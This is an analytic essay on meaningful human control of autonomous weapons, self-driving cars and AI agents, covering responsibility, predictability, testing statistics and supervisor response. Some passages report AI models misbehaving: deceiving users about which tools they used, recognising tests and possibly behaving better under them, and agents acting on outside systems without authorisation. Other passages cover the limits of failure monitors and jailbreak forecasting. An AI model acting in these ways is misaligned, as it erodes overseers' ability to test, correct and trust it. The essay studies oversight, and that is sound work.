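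The moral domain extends the usual operational design domain to cover what a system ought to be used for, as well as what it can do. A hammer can serve as a weapon, but people ought to use it only on nails, and designers must set a similar limit for a machine. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues explain only one property, compatible representations, in terms of prediction. They want people to have mental models that let them "describe, explain and predict" what the system does. But they also state that nobody can predict the behaviour of such systems precisely over time. The two claims are consistent if the mental models need to support only rough predictions.

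The property of ability and authority depends on timing as well as power. A driver may have the right to take over from a self-driving car, but she can't use it if the car warns her of danger only at the last second. She has to recognise early enough that the car may be heading for a situation outside its domain. In another of their examples, an employer who approves a computer's hiring recommendations without assessing the candidates himself has the authority to choose but lacks the ability.

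*Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (Calvert, 2025) derives nine principles from work on defence, automated driving and healthcare. Two are tracking and tracing. The other seven are to distinguish near from distant control, consider the whole system, apply the concept to both design and evaluation, update systems and people in light of experience, involve many stakeholders, clearly divide work between human and machine, and build in redundancy. None of the nine is predictability, although Calvert's review of earlier work cites both Roff and Moyes's demand for predictable technology and a design method in which partners should be able to predict each other. The tracing principle does require people to understand what the system can and can't do.

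Calvert's principle of updating could undermine that appreciation. He thinks a machine's learning during use can improve human control, because the machine may come to follow human reasons better. Wood and Wallach oppose such learning in weapons. If the drone's software changes every night, the officer's knowledge of its weaknesses may be out of date by morning, even if the changes improve the drone on average. Calvert's principle is safe only if someone examines the changed system before relying on it.

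### Prediction by the back door

Tracking requires that the drone would hold its fire if a crew surrendered, which is a conditional prediction. It doesn't require anyone to predict whether a crew will surrender. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven want a system to be "demonstrably and verifiably" responsive to reasons, so somebody must have evidence that the conditional prediction is true. Without that requirement, an untested drone might count as under control because it happened to respond correctly.

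Tests can provide such evidence. Suppose that engineers stage 300 surrenders and the drone holds its fire every time. If its true failure rate were 1%, it would have achieved this perfect record with a probability of only

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

The engineers can therefore be fairly confident that the drone fails in fewer than one surrender in a hundred. This statistical prediction applies only to surrenders like the staged ones. If every crew in the tests waved a white sheet, the drone may have learned to recognise sheets, as the program in the photograph example learned to recognise snow, and it may fire on a crew who raise their hands. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a system may work with probabilities and that people may have to set a reasonable threshold for how reliably it must respond.

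Engineers also can't test whether a drone responds to surrender unless someone has thought of that case. They needn't know when or where a new reason will arise, but they must foresee what kinds may arise, unless the drone can recognise moral reasons that nobody has described to it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven doubted in 2018 that existing weapons could recognise even the kinds of reason that engineers had foreseen. They agreed with critics that a weapon that starts attacks without supervision in an unstructured environment would not be under meaningful human control.

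Tracing also depends on foresight. The lawyer Mark Roorda argued that a commander who follows NATO's procedures for choosing targets can keep an autonomous weapon under control without taking part in the attack itself. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree that control doesn't have to be direct, but doubt that commanders understand the weapons well enough. They cite Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, who lists what a general would have to consider before using such a weapon. The list includes whether civilians may be present, whether the weapon can comply with the law in that place, whether conditions may come to require closer supervision, whether her staff could switch it off at once, and whether the enemy could tamper with its software. She would have to make a forecast to answer almost all of these questions, but she wouldn't need to know the specific target.

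So the reasons view still requires people to be able to foresee which situations might matter and predict how the system would respond to them. The weak reading of the demand for prediction requires much the same, but the officer must also estimate how likely those situations are. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven don't explicitly ask for such estimates, although an officer who had no idea of the chances would hardly understand the possible effects of her decision.

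### The thermostat objection

Wood argues that control doesn't require tracking reasons, using the office thermostat that can't detect that a visitor's health requires a warm room. Even an ordinary thermostat fixed at 72 °F would fail to track reasons, since it responds only to temperature. Yet Wood thinks the owner obviously controls his thermostat, even if he can change the setting only early in the morning and forgets about his visitor. Wood adds that international law doesn't require weapons to track reasons, because weapons don't make decisions.

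The best reply is that Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply the tracking condition to the whole system, including the people who operate it. The thermostat alone can't respond to the visitor's illness, but the owner and the thermostat together can, because the owner would have chosen a warmer setting if he had remembered in the morning. A process can pass Fischer and Ravizza's test if it would respond to strong reasons in enough circumstances, even if the person overlooks a reason on one occasion. The thermostat also serves the owner's reason for using it, which is to be comfortable. The case of the unscrupulous commander shows that a device can satisfy the tracking condition while ignoring reasons that its user ought to have considered.

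This reply works only if somebody in the system can still respond when the reason arises. If the visitor arrives in good health and falls ill at noon, neither the owner nor the thermostat can do anything about the temperature until the next morning. Wood could still say that the owner controls the thermostat, but the owner doesn't control whether his visitor gets cold. A soldier can respond to new reasons until he throws a grenade, which explodes a few seconds later. The officer's drone, however, may be out of contact for most of two hours. During that time, the drone must respond to new reasons itself, or the officer must have foreseen and provided for them before launch.

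Another objection is that "reasons" can mean two things. A motivating reason is a person's state of mind, such as the officer's intention to destroy the vehicle. A normative reason is a fact that counts for or against an action, such as the crew's surrender. If the officer doesn't know about the surrender, a drone that tracks her state of mind will fire, while one that tracks the facts won't. *Meaningful human control and variable autonomy in human-robot teams for firefighting* reports the criticism that advocates of tracking define it by states of mind but base their conclusions about responsibility on responsiveness to facts. The surrender is a reason for everyone, so a drone's response to it doesn't show whether the officer, the designer or anyone else is responsible. If this is right, tracking can't establish who is responsible for the drone, so tracing has to.

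### The responsibility gap

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that for some machines nobody can fairly answer. His argument can be set out as follows:

1. It is fair to hold people responsible for what a machine does only if they can know enough about its behaviour and control it.
2. Some machines go on learning after they leave the factory, and neither the manufacturer nor the operator can predict what they will then do.
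3. So it isn't fair to hold either of them responsible for what such a machine does.

Matthias called the result a responsibility gap, and thought society must either give up such machines or live with the gap. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven share part of his worry, warning that it may be unfair to hold people responsible who lack the relevant knowledge and opportunity, however strongly politicians want someone to blame.

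The argument goes too far in cases like the drunk driver's. She couldn't predict the particular crash, but it is fair to blame her because she knew that this sort of thing might happen. Similarly, an officer who knows that her drone sometimes misidentifies lorries as armoured vehicles can answer for such an error, even though she couldn't have predicted which lorry it would misidentify. The gap remains for harms of a kind that nobody could have foreseen. Kiener's strict answerability would still require someone to explain such a harm, but not to take the blame for it.

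### The moral gambit

Taddeo and Blanchard think people can close the gap by accepting blame in advance. They start from the traditional view that a person is morally responsible for an effect only if she intended it, caused it, understood what might follow, and had a choice. An unpredictable machine makes the first three conditions hard to meet, because deliberate choices may cause a result that nobody intended, and its users can't consider consequences they can't foresee.

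They don't think it is enough to blame whoever is in charge. A senior officer who takes responsibility only because of her rank may become a scapegoat, and may know less about the weapon than her subordinates, because information tends to lose detail as it passes up the chain of command. Instead they propose a "moral gambit". The people who design, develop or deploy the system know that it may do something unpredicted. They do all they can to limit the harm, hope that nothing goes wrong, and agree beforehand to take moral responsibility if something does.

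The gambit must be voluntary, so an army can't impose it as part of the job, and a person can take it only if she is free not to use the system. She must also understand the machine and the place where she will use it. Her institution must support her by choosing software that people can interpret, assessing how predictable it is, and giving her prompt and accurate information. It must also weigh the risks and benefits of each use, minimise the danger of lethal effects, and arrange audits and remedies for mistakes.

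Taddeo and Blanchard allow the gambit only for systems not intended to kill. Otherwise, whoever takes the gambit would be gambling with other people's lives, and can't accept that risk on their behalf. Civilians are immune from attack, and even soldiers, who may lawfully be killed, can expect not to be killed carelessly because someone lost a bet. The patrol drone doesn't qualify if its missiles are meant to kill the crews of armoured vehicles. If the officer sent it only against empty vehicles, it would count as non-lethal by purpose, although it might still kill a family sheltering beside one.

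This makes the boundary less sharp than it looks, since the family's lives are at stake in both cases. Taddeo and Blanchard deal with this by requiring a high level of assurance that the risk of unintended deaths is as low as possible. But nobody can give that assurance without predicting how often such deaths are likely to happen, so accepting responsibility for unpredictable outcomes depends partly on prediction.

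### Accepting blame and having control

Taddeo and Blanchard offer the gambit as an account of responsibility, not of control. Accepting blame for an outcome doesn't give a person control over it. If the officer signs a statement before launch accepting blame for whatever the drone does, the drone will fly the same route and attack the same vehicles as it would have without her signature.

Her acceptance may still have an indirect effect. Knowing that she will have to answer for the results, she may ask the designers about lorries with poles, shorten the patrol, or decide not to launch. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven have this effect in mind when they insist that tracing is meant to ensure that someone is able and motivated to prevent an accident, and not only to find someone to blame afterwards. But her control then comes from finding things out and making changes, and she could have done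 both without signing anything.

A person can also have control without accepting blame. The commander who knowingly uses an unlawful weapon may deny all responsibility afterwards, but she chose the attack, and the weapon did what she wanted. Conversely, an officer may sincerely accept blame for an act she didn't control. If the drone kills the surrendering crew while the radio is down, she can apologise to their families and resign her commission, but she couldn't have stopped the missile.

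## How far behaviour in changing environments can be predicted

Each view of control requires someone to make a forecast. The designer of an autopilot needs to know how strong gusts can get, the officer needs to know who may enter her square, and engineers who test a drone's response to surrender need to know what surrenders look like. How accurate these forecasts can be depends on the source of the uncertainty, because better instruments help a great deal with some sources and hardly at all with others.

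### Uncertainty that grows with time

Suppose a self-driving car knows the exact position and speed of the car in front. The other driver may brake or accelerate by up to 3 m/s² at any moment. After t seconds, his car may be ahead of or behind the position it would have reached at constant speed by as much as

½ × 3 × t² metres

If a driver can brake or accelerate at up to 3 m/s², the car can be as far as 1.5 m from the position expected at constant speed after one second, 13.5 m after three seconds and 150 m after ten. A better sensor wouldn't narrow this range, because it comes from decisions the driver has yet to make. Knowing that a braking car stops rather than reverses would narrow it a little. A car travelling at 15 m/s stops after five seconds of braking at 3 m/s², so after ten seconds it can be at most 112.5 m behind the expected position.

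The self-driving car does not need the ten-second forecast. If it is also travelling at 15 m/s, reacts in half a second and brakes at 6 m/s², it can stop in three seconds, so it needs to forecast only about that far ahead. It can also make a new forecast several times a second. The drone's missile takes 20 seconds to arrive, and by then a person running at 5 m/s could have reached the target from 100 m away. The officer's forecast has to cover two hours, in which the same person could walk across the square.

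### Chaos

Mathematicians call a system chaotic if small errors in measuring its starting state grow exponentially, as they do for the weather. An initial error of size ε grows to about ε·e^(λt) after time t, where λ, the Lyapunov exponent, is the average rate of growth. If a forecast becomes useless once the error reaches size E, its horizon is about

T = (1/λ) × ln(E/ε)

Measuring the starting state a thousand times more accurately adds ln(1000)/λ, or about 6.9/λ, to the horizon. If small errors in a weather forecast double every two days, λ is about 0.35 per day and the improvement adds 20 days. If errors in a forecast of the eddies behind a row of houses double every ten seconds, the same improvement adds only 100 seconds.

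Something that grows exponentially can still be controlled. The drone's tilt also grew exponentially, with λ = ln 1.2 ≈ 0.18 per step, and the autopilot kept it small by measuring it again at every step. Chaotic behaviour can also be bounded and predicted statistically. Nobody can forecast the weather in London for a particular day next July, but July will almost certainly be warmer than January. An officer who needs to know the strongest wind her drone is likely to meet can look up the records for the season.

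### Errors that compound

Many AI agents work in long sequences of steps, and one bad step can ruin the result. If each step succeeds 99% of the time and the steps are independent, the chance of getting through 100 of them without an error is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

To finish nine times out of ten, the agent would need to be about 99.9% reliable at each step. An agent that notices and repairs half of its errors would finish about 61% of the time (0.995¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.61), which is better than the first figure suggests. If errors come in clusters, as in Yan and colleagues' model, more runs have no errors for the same average error rate, but the bad runs contain several errors each.

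The same arithmetic applies to repeated tasks. In *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, Zhu and Cai (2026) warn that a single success doesn't establish how often an agent succeeds. They cite a benchmark of customer-service tasks on which agents that sometimes succeeded did much worse when they had to succeed on every repetition. An agent that succeeds in 80% of independent attempts succeeds eight times in a row only 17% of the time.

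### Conditions that differ from the tests

Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions in which people trained or tested a system and those it meets in use. It can change the error rate even if the system itself stays the same. Suppose the drone's software mistakes 0.1% of lorries for armoured vehicles in clear air and 2% in fog. If 95% of the test images were clear, the measured error rate is

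0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 2% ≈ 0.2%

which is the rate of two in a thousand assumed for the drone at the outset. In a valley where fog covers half the lorries, the rate is about 1%. With 40 lorries per patrol, the chance of at least one mistake rises from one patrol in thirteen to about one in three.

An officer who knows both error rates and has a weather forecast can do this calculation herself, but not for a condition that nobody thought to record. Al-Shareefy, Butler and Hoang (2024), in *An AIC-based approach for articulating unpredictable problems in open complex environments*, re-examined a camera system meant to detect other aircraft. An earlier team had described the system's surroundings by weather, aircraft type, time of day and region. Al-Shareefy and colleagues worked through a fixed series of questions and listed 104 factors, including the sun's position relative to the camera, birds,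 and the tilt of the other aircraft. They didn't measure how much these factors affect detection, and their list may still be incomplete.

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, measured how much a change in conditions worsens predictions. They work at OpenAI and wanted to forecast how often new models would misbehave after release, for instance by deceiving users about which tools they had used. They took real conversations with an earlier model, had the new model write the next reply, and counted the bad replies. With recent conversations, their forecasts were wrong by a factor of 1.75 on average. With public conversations from 2023 and 2024, the factor rose to 2.44, so the forecasts were less accurate but still useful.

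### Systems that change after release

Most AI systems stop learning before people use them. In Homeland Security Newswire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control*, the researcher Ayeza Areej, like Wood and Wallach, is wary of weapons that go on learning in use. She offers no measurements, but an example can illustrate the danger. Suppose that 1% of the vehicles in the valley are milk tankers, and the drone mistakes 0.2% of vehicles for targets, whether or not they are tankers. After it learns from the day's images one night, its error rate falls to 0.1% for ordinary vehicles but rises to 5% for tankers. The overall error rate falls to about 0.15%, but the drone is now 25 times as likely to mistake a milk tanker for a target.

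Software that doesn't learn can change too, because its makers keep adjusting it. Williams and colleagues tracked the weekly rates of different kinds of misbehaviour in OpenAI's models. For the typical kind, the rate varied more while a single model was in use than between one model and the next. OpenAI was changing the models' standing instructions during those periods, so the variation may have had several causes, but a forecast made at release would have gone out of date whatever the cause.

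### Many systems together

Systems that are predictable on their own can be unpredictable in combination. The biologist Michael Eisen described two Amazon booksellers who used simple pricing programs in 2011. One program set its price at 1.27 times its rival's, and the other at 0.998 times its rival's. Each round of adjustments therefore multiplied both prices by about 1.27, and the price of a textbook on flies rose to more than $23 million before anyone intervened. Either seller could have predicted how his own program would respond to a given price, but he needed to know the other program's rule to predict the price itself.

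The number of possible interactions grows faster than the number of systems. Ten drones form 45 pairs and a hundred drones form 4,950, before counting larger groups. Copies of the same software also tend to fail in the same circumstances. Zhu and Cai list correlated failure among the drawbacks of organising AI agents into teams, so a second agent may do little to catch the first one's errors.

People respond to machines as well. Al-Shareefy and colleagues describe a food delivery robot in Los Angeles that reached the tape around a crime scene. A cameraman lifted the tape and the robot drove through. Its designers could have tested how it behaved at barriers without considering that a bystander might remove one.

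### Adversaries

An error rate from tests is a reliable guide to errors in use only if nobody is choosing the cases the system meets. If the drone mistakes two lorries in a thousand for armoured vehicles, an enemy who discovers what those two have in common can give as many lorries as he likes the same features, so that the drone mistakes them too. Areej notes that an enemy can also use camouflage and deception to corrupt what a learning weapon observes, and so affect what it learns.

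Even an enemy who knows nothing about a system's weaknesses may succeed by trying many times. If each attempt has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, the chance that at least one of 10,000 independent attempts succeeds is about 63%. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) had a language model write thousands of requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, and measured how likely various models were to give a particular harmful answer to each. They found that the chance of at least one success could be high even when no single request was likely to work. The simulated attackers didn't learn from failed attempts the way human attackers would, so the results may understate the danger.

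Adversaries can also exploit good behaviour that they can predict. Suppose there are two roads through the valley and the drone has time to watch only one. If it watches the north road on 90% of patrols and the enemy knows this, he sends his vehicles south and meets the drone only 10% of the time. If the drone picks a road at random with equal chances, he meets it half the time whichever road he takes. The officer can no longer predict which road the drone will watch on a given patrol, but she is more likely to achieve what she wants. She can still make a statistical prediction, because she knows how often the drone will watch each road.

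### What testing can show

If a system fails with probability p in each independent trial, the probability of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ, which drops to 5% when p is about 3/n. Engineers who see no failures in n trials can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. If they see exactly one failure, the limit rises to about 4.7/n.

This rule is why the 300 staged surrenders put an upper limit of about 1% on the drone's failure rate. OpenAI used the same reasoning for a sample of 100,000 conversations, which has a 95% chance of containing at least one case of a misbehaviour whose true rate is about 0.003%. A company would need about three million trials without a failure to show that the failure rate is below one in a million. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that a simulation of a million conversations will probably miss a catastrophic failure that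 happens once in ten million.

As with the staged surrenders, the limit holds only for conditions like those in the trials. Three thousand near-identical runs may also provide no more information than a few varied ones.

A further difficulty is that AI models can sometimes detect when they are being tested. Williams and colleagues gave records of a model's work to separate copies of the same model and asked whether each record came from a test. The copies classified as tests at least 98.9% of the traditional tests but only 5.4% of real conversations. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, a clean record in such tests doesn't establish an upper limit on its failure rate in use. Simulated conversations based on real ones reduced this problem. Their rates on all three of the study's measures of test awareness were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real use.

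Realistic tests can also be dangerous. In 2026, AI agents under test acted on outside systems without authorisation. To avoid such harm, Williams and colleagues used a second model to imitate the responses of a coding agent's tools, such as a file system or a network service. They gave the imitator a copy of the code and records of earlier responses. When a third model was asked to tell real sessions from imitations, it wrongly picked the imitation as real 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Without the code and records, the figure was 11.6%.

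### Certification in place of human control

If tests can establish how often a system fails, perhaps people should rely on them instead of on a human supervisor. Mary Cummings, an engineer and former US Navy fighter pilot, proposed something similar in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019). She argued that human control doesn't guarantee fewer mistakes, because people often choose targets badly under pressure or with poor information. She would rather demand "meaningful human certification", in which, before anyone uses a weapon, people establish through rigorous testing that it performs well enough.

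The 3/n rule shows where this could work. Suppose trained soldiers misidentify 1% of vehicles in a certain kind of terrain. An army could test a drone on several hundred vehicles there, and if it made no errors, that would be good evidence that it does better than the soldiers. But the army would need millions of trials under realistic conditions to certify that the drone almost never makes an error that might kill hundreds of people.

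Even if the drone is certified, the officer still has to predict whether her valley will resemble the test conditions for the next two hours. The certifiers can tell her how often the drone fails in the conditions they tested, but if the valley differs, the certificate gives her no error rate to rely on. An enemy who captures a drone can look for conditions that the certifiers didn't test.

Areej adds that a certificate applies to a system as it was at a particular time, so it becomes less meaningful if the system keeps learning. If the drone's software changed every night, the army would have 365 versions to certify in a year. If each version needed 3,000 trials without a failure to put an upper limit of 0.1% on its failure rate, the army would need about 1.1 million trials. It could avoid most of these trials by stopping the drone from learning in the field, or by approving updates only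 a few times a year.

### What no algorithm can decide

The mathematician Henry Rice proved in 1953 that, for a very wide class of properties, no algorithm can examine every possible program and always answer correctly whether it has the property. The class includes every property of what programs compute, as opposed to how their code is written, that some programs have and others lack. Certifiers therefore cannot replace tests with a program that reads the code of any machine and always decides correctly whether it is safe.

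Alfonseca and colleagues (2021) made a related argument about harm in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*. Suppose a checker could decide, for any program, whether running it would harm people. For any program P that can't affect the outside world, we could write a new program that runs P and then does something harmful. The new program would harm people exactly when P finishes, so we could use the checker to find out whether P finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this for every program, so the checker can't exist. Alfonseca and colleagues concluded that nobody can write a procedure guaranteed to contain every possible superintelligent machine.

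Both results apply only to a single method that must give a correct answer for every program. Engineers can still prove that one particular program is safe, or use only designs simple enough to check. Suppose the part of the drone that releases missiles depends on 20 yes-or-no conditions. A computer can test all 2²⁰ combinations, or about a million. The monitor that kept the drone within 4 degrees of level could be checked with a line of algebra, although the neural network it guarded might be impossible to analyse. Engineers can also use a checker that sometimes returns "not proven" and reject every design that gets this result, erring on the side of caution as they do with reachable sets.

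The theorems assume unlimited memory, which no real computer has. But even 300 bits of memory have about 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible states, far too many to check one by one. A proof about the software also cannot show whether a family is sheltering beside the target.

### Predicting success instead of behaviour

Where proof is not feasible, researchers have tried to forecast whether an AI system will do well, rather than exactly what it will do. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* sets out a research programme with this aim. It describes six imaginary self-driving cars that each succeed on 62.5% of journeys. One has trouble on winding roads and another in fog, while two others fail in no obvious pattern. A passenger who knows the road and the weather can tell when to trust the first two cars, so they are more useful than the others despite having the same success rate.

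The programme measures unpredictability by the average error of the best available forecaster, given a fixed budget of data and computing power. A system may therefore become more predictable because someone has found a better way to forecast it. Some error may remain whatever the budget. If a system succeeds at random 70% of the time, the best possible forecast is always "70%", and its average squared error is

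0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21

Predictability alone isn't enough, since a car that always crashes is perfectly predictable. The programme therefore looks for a "validity envelope", the largest set of conditions in which a system performs well enough and people can forecast its performance accurately enough. This resembles an operational design domain, but its boundary comes from measuring how accurate the forecasts are.

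Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, applied the idea to 15 language models. They had a model rate 16,108 questions from 63 tasks on 18 scales, such as how much logical reasoning or knowledge of social science each question demands. They then trained a simple program that used these ratings, and a measure of how easy each question was to guess, to predict whether a given model would answer correctly. They scored the program by AUROC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen incorrect one. Random predictions score 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

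In a second measured case of distribution shift, the program averaged 0.84 on familiar kinds of questions, 0.81 on tasks it had not seen in training, and 0.75 on entirely new benchmarks. A rival method based on the words in the questions fell from about 0.81 to 0.48, slightly worse than guessing. The strongest model in the study was OpenAI's o1, which newer models have long since overtaken. Zhou and colleagues had few questions hard enough to challenge even o1.

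Language models predict their own performance less reliably. *RPRA* (2026) tested how well they could predict a judge's scores for their answers. Their accuracy varied widely between sets of questions, and the smaller models typically did no better than random guessing.

### Hard tasks and bad runs

Ge, Kryvosheieva and Fried (2026), in *Agent psychometrics*, extended such forecasts to coding agents, using features of the task and the agent. According to Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, their method reached an AUROC of 0.841 on unseen tasks. Other researchers have built programs that monitor an agent as it works and predict whether it will fail, and they often report scores between 0.85 and 0.94. A supervisor with a monitor that good could stop bad runs early.

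Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues show that these scores may be misleading. They describe an agent that attempted two programming tasks ten times each, solving one nine times and the other once. A predictor that gives every attempt at the first task a 10% chance of failure, and every attempt at the second a 90% chance, has an AUROC of 0.90 over all 20 attempts. Yet its predictions use nothing specific to any individual attempt, so they can't distinguish the attempts at a task that will fail from those that will succeed.

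The same thing happened in a larger collection of about 80,000 runs. A predictor using only each model's failure rate on each task scored 0.945 overall, but exactly 0.5, the level of guessing, when comparing runs of the same task by the same model. Monitors using the early steps of a run scored only 0.50 to 0.55 on that comparison. In replays of recorded runs on a fixed budget, stopping runs early helped only once a monitor's score reached about 0.84 to 0.93. In one collection, the monitors' score rose from 0.52 after two turns to 0.65 after twenty, but in another it stayed at the level of guessing throughout.

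So people can assign an agent tasks at which it usually succeeds, but a supervisor gets little early warning that a particular run is going wrong. Task difficulty may also explain Yan and colleagues' finding that past errors help to predict new ones, because a hard session can produce many errors even if none of them causes the next.

### Forecasting rare failures

Testers who see no failures can bound the failure rate with the 3/n rule, but they can sometimes learn more from near misses. Jones and colleagues did this by estimating how likely a harmful answer was to each request, even when the model hadn't given one. They plotted the ten highest probabilities on a scale where extreme values tend to fall along a straight line as the number of requests grows, then extended the line to forecast the highest probability in a much larger set of requests.

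In one comparison, Jones and colleagues used 900 requests to forecast the worst case among 90,000. For misuse, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. That margin is wide, but it may still allow a company to judge that it should expect a certain failure within days of release instead of years. Across their misuse experiments, the method underestimated the worst case 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method. They drew both sets of requests from the same source, so they didn't test what happens when users start asking for different things.

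Williams and colleagues checked their simulation's forecasts against what happened after release. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four versions of OpenAI's GPT-5 series and tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. For GPT-5.4, they fixed their forecasts before looking at the evaluation data, though they had improved the method after the model's release. Where they could compare the simulation with OpenAI's usual difficult test prompts, on kinds of misbehaviour whose rates changed by at least half, the simulation predicted the direction of change correctly 92% of the time and the prompts 54%. Forecast and actual rates were closely correlated on a logarithmic scale (r = 0.91).

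The worst forecast was of how often the model would use its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The researchers predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations and found 35.2, about 21 times as many. They attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and real environments. If the two had matched perfectly, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

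Overall, the simulation did no better than assuming that each rate would stay as it was for the previous model. It did better for 8 of the 11 kinds of misbehaviour whose rates changed by at least half, which are the ones people most need to forecast. But all these changes occurred between successive models in one series. Williams and colleagues warn that their results are no evidence that the method would still work after a sudden change in a model's abilities.

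## Whether supervisors can anticipate a system and intervene in time

Programs that monitor AI agents give little early warning that a particular run is going wrong. To catch the errors that tests missed, a human supervisor would have to do better, and early enough to intervene. Suppose the patrol drone displays its chosen target 10 seconds before it fires. The supervisor needs 12 seconds to check whether the vehicle is a farm lorry and 3 more to send a command to hold fire. If she waits for the display, she will be 5 seconds late. She can stop the drone from firing only if she starts checking that vehicle at least 5 seconds before the display, because she expects the drone to choose it.

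### Situation awareness

Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, therefore treat anticipation as part of supervision. In *Meaning-less Human Control*, Bode and Watts (2021) quote an established definition of situation awareness by the engineer Mica Endsley, which has three levels: perceiving what is in the surroundings, understanding what it means, and projecting what it will do in the near future. The drone's supervisor perceives a shape on her screen, understands that it is a lorry with a pole on its roof, and projects that the drone will take it for an armoured vehicle. Without that projection, she can react to the drone's choice but can't prepare for it.

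Projection covers only the near future. In *Team Design Patterns for Meaningful Human Control in Responsible Military Artificial Intelligence*, van Diggelen, Boshuijzen-van Burken and Abbass (2025) distinguish it from "anticipatory awareness", the ability to imagine later situations not directly connected to the present one. In their example, a person plans a drone's route over a village to avoid the sacred buildings but doesn't anticipate a funeral procession, an oversight they say could cause a loss of control. The patrol drone's officer needs anticipatory awareness before launch, and its supervisor needs projection during the patrol.

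Boardman and McNeish, in *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, list prediction as one of six dimensions of human control drawn from earlier work for NATO. A user's control increases with her freedom to choose, her ability to change the system's behaviour, the time she has to do so, her understanding of the situation and of the system, and her ability to predict what the system will do in different circumstances. These dimensions describe a good supervisor, but experiments and accident records are needed to show how closely real supervisors match that description.

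### Taking over from an automated car

Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, combined the results of 129 studies of how long drivers take to resume control from an automated car. On average, drivers took over sooner when the situation was more urgent, when they weren't holding a device or doing a visual task, and when they had taken over earlier in the experiment. They were also quicker when the car alerted them with a sound or a vibration than when it gave only a visual signal or no alert. Age made no consistent difference.

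The effect of urgency suggests that part of the delay is a choice, since a driver who has ten seconds may see no reason to hurry. A long average therefore doesn't prove that drivers can't respond faster. But averages can also make drivers look safer than they are. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* shows that individual times varied more where the mean time was longer. Suppose take-over times have a mean of 3 seconds and a standard deviation of 1.5 seconds, and follow a lognormal distribution, which has a long tail of slow responses. About one driver in a hundred will then take more than 8 seconds. At 30 metres per second, the car travels 90 metres in 3 seconds and 240 metres in 8. If a distracting task doubles both the mean and the standard deviation, about one driver in a hundred will take more than 16 seconds.

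Two of the researchers, Martens and Zhang (2020), gave a similar warning in a later talk, *Transition from automated to manual driving*. They pointed out that individual drivers could have been much slower than the averages in their earlier analysis, and that collisions are outliers. They added that the analysis measured how soon people took over, not how well. A driver who takes the wheel within two seconds may still swerve into the next lane.

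These results suggest that drivers don't need to predict when a car will fail, provided that the car alerts them. The car's designers must then predict its failures instead, because the car has to detect several seconds ahead that it is approaching a situation it can't handle. Without an alert, the driver has to notice the danger herself.

### Surprises in the cockpit

Automation surprises even airline pilots, who have far more training than drivers. In the 1980s the psychologist Earl Wiener reported that crews of highly automated aircraft often asked what the computer was doing, why it was doing it, and what it would do next. Researchers use the term "automation surprise" for cases where equipment is working properly but does something its operators didn't expect. A common cause is that the crew believe the autopilot is in one mode when it is in another.

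On 20 January 1992, an Airbus A320 flew into a mountain near Strasbourg, killing 87 of the 96 people on board. Investigators thought the pilots had probably meant to descend at 3.3 degrees but had entered the number while the autopilot was in a mode that treated it as 3,300 feet per minute. At 150 knots, a descent of 3.3 degrees loses only about 900 feet per minute. The pilots had the authority to level off, and their instruments showed how fast they were descending.

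If this is what happened, the crew had a prediction but didn't check it against the instruments in time. The accident illustrates why supervisors need expectations even when they have good feedback. To see that a descent of 3,300 feet a minute is alarming, a pilot needs an expected rate to compare it with, such as 900. The expectation can be rough, since a range of 600 to 1,200 would give the pilot the same reason for alarm.

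### Practice that supervisors no longer get

In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation" in which an operator's skill and awareness decline as the machine becomes able to do more, so the operator is least prepared to step in when it matters most. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies this idea to AI agents.

If the patrol drone makes eight mistaken identifications in a hundred patrols, its supervisor sees one every 12 or 13 patrols. If engineers make its software ten times as accurate, she sees one every 125 patrols, or about every four months if it flies daily, so she gets little practice in recognising mistakes and has little reason to expect one. But even if she then catches none, fewer than one mistake gets through per hundred patrols, compared with four if she had caught half of the original mistakes. Bainbridge's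 irony is therefore a reason not to rely on the supervisor, but it doesn't show that the drone was safer when it made more mistakes.

Mitchell and colleagues cite studies in which prolonged use of automation was associated with weaker critical thinking and less vigilance. They also describe "approval fatigue", in which people who must repeatedly approve an agent's requests stop checking them closely. Companies often train models on human feedback, so careless approvals may also affect how later agents behave. Their position paper makes a decline in supervisors' skills plausible but doesn't measure one, and some of the studies it cites concern other tasks, such as essay writing.

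### The air-defence record

Armies have had automated air defences for decades, so these weapons have a longer record than AI agents. Bode and Watts catalogued 28 of them and closely examined four that had shot down airliners or friendly aircraft.

The US Army used the Patriot missile system in automatic mode during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Once the crew set it to "ready", it could fire without further human action, though they had a few seconds to veto an attack. Two of its 11 engagements in the invasion (18%) hit friendly jets, a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, and killed three people. With so few engagements, the long-run rate of hitting friendly jets could plausibly be anywhere between about 2% and 52%. In a third incident, an American F-16 pilot attacked a Patriot battery after realising that its radar had locked on to him.

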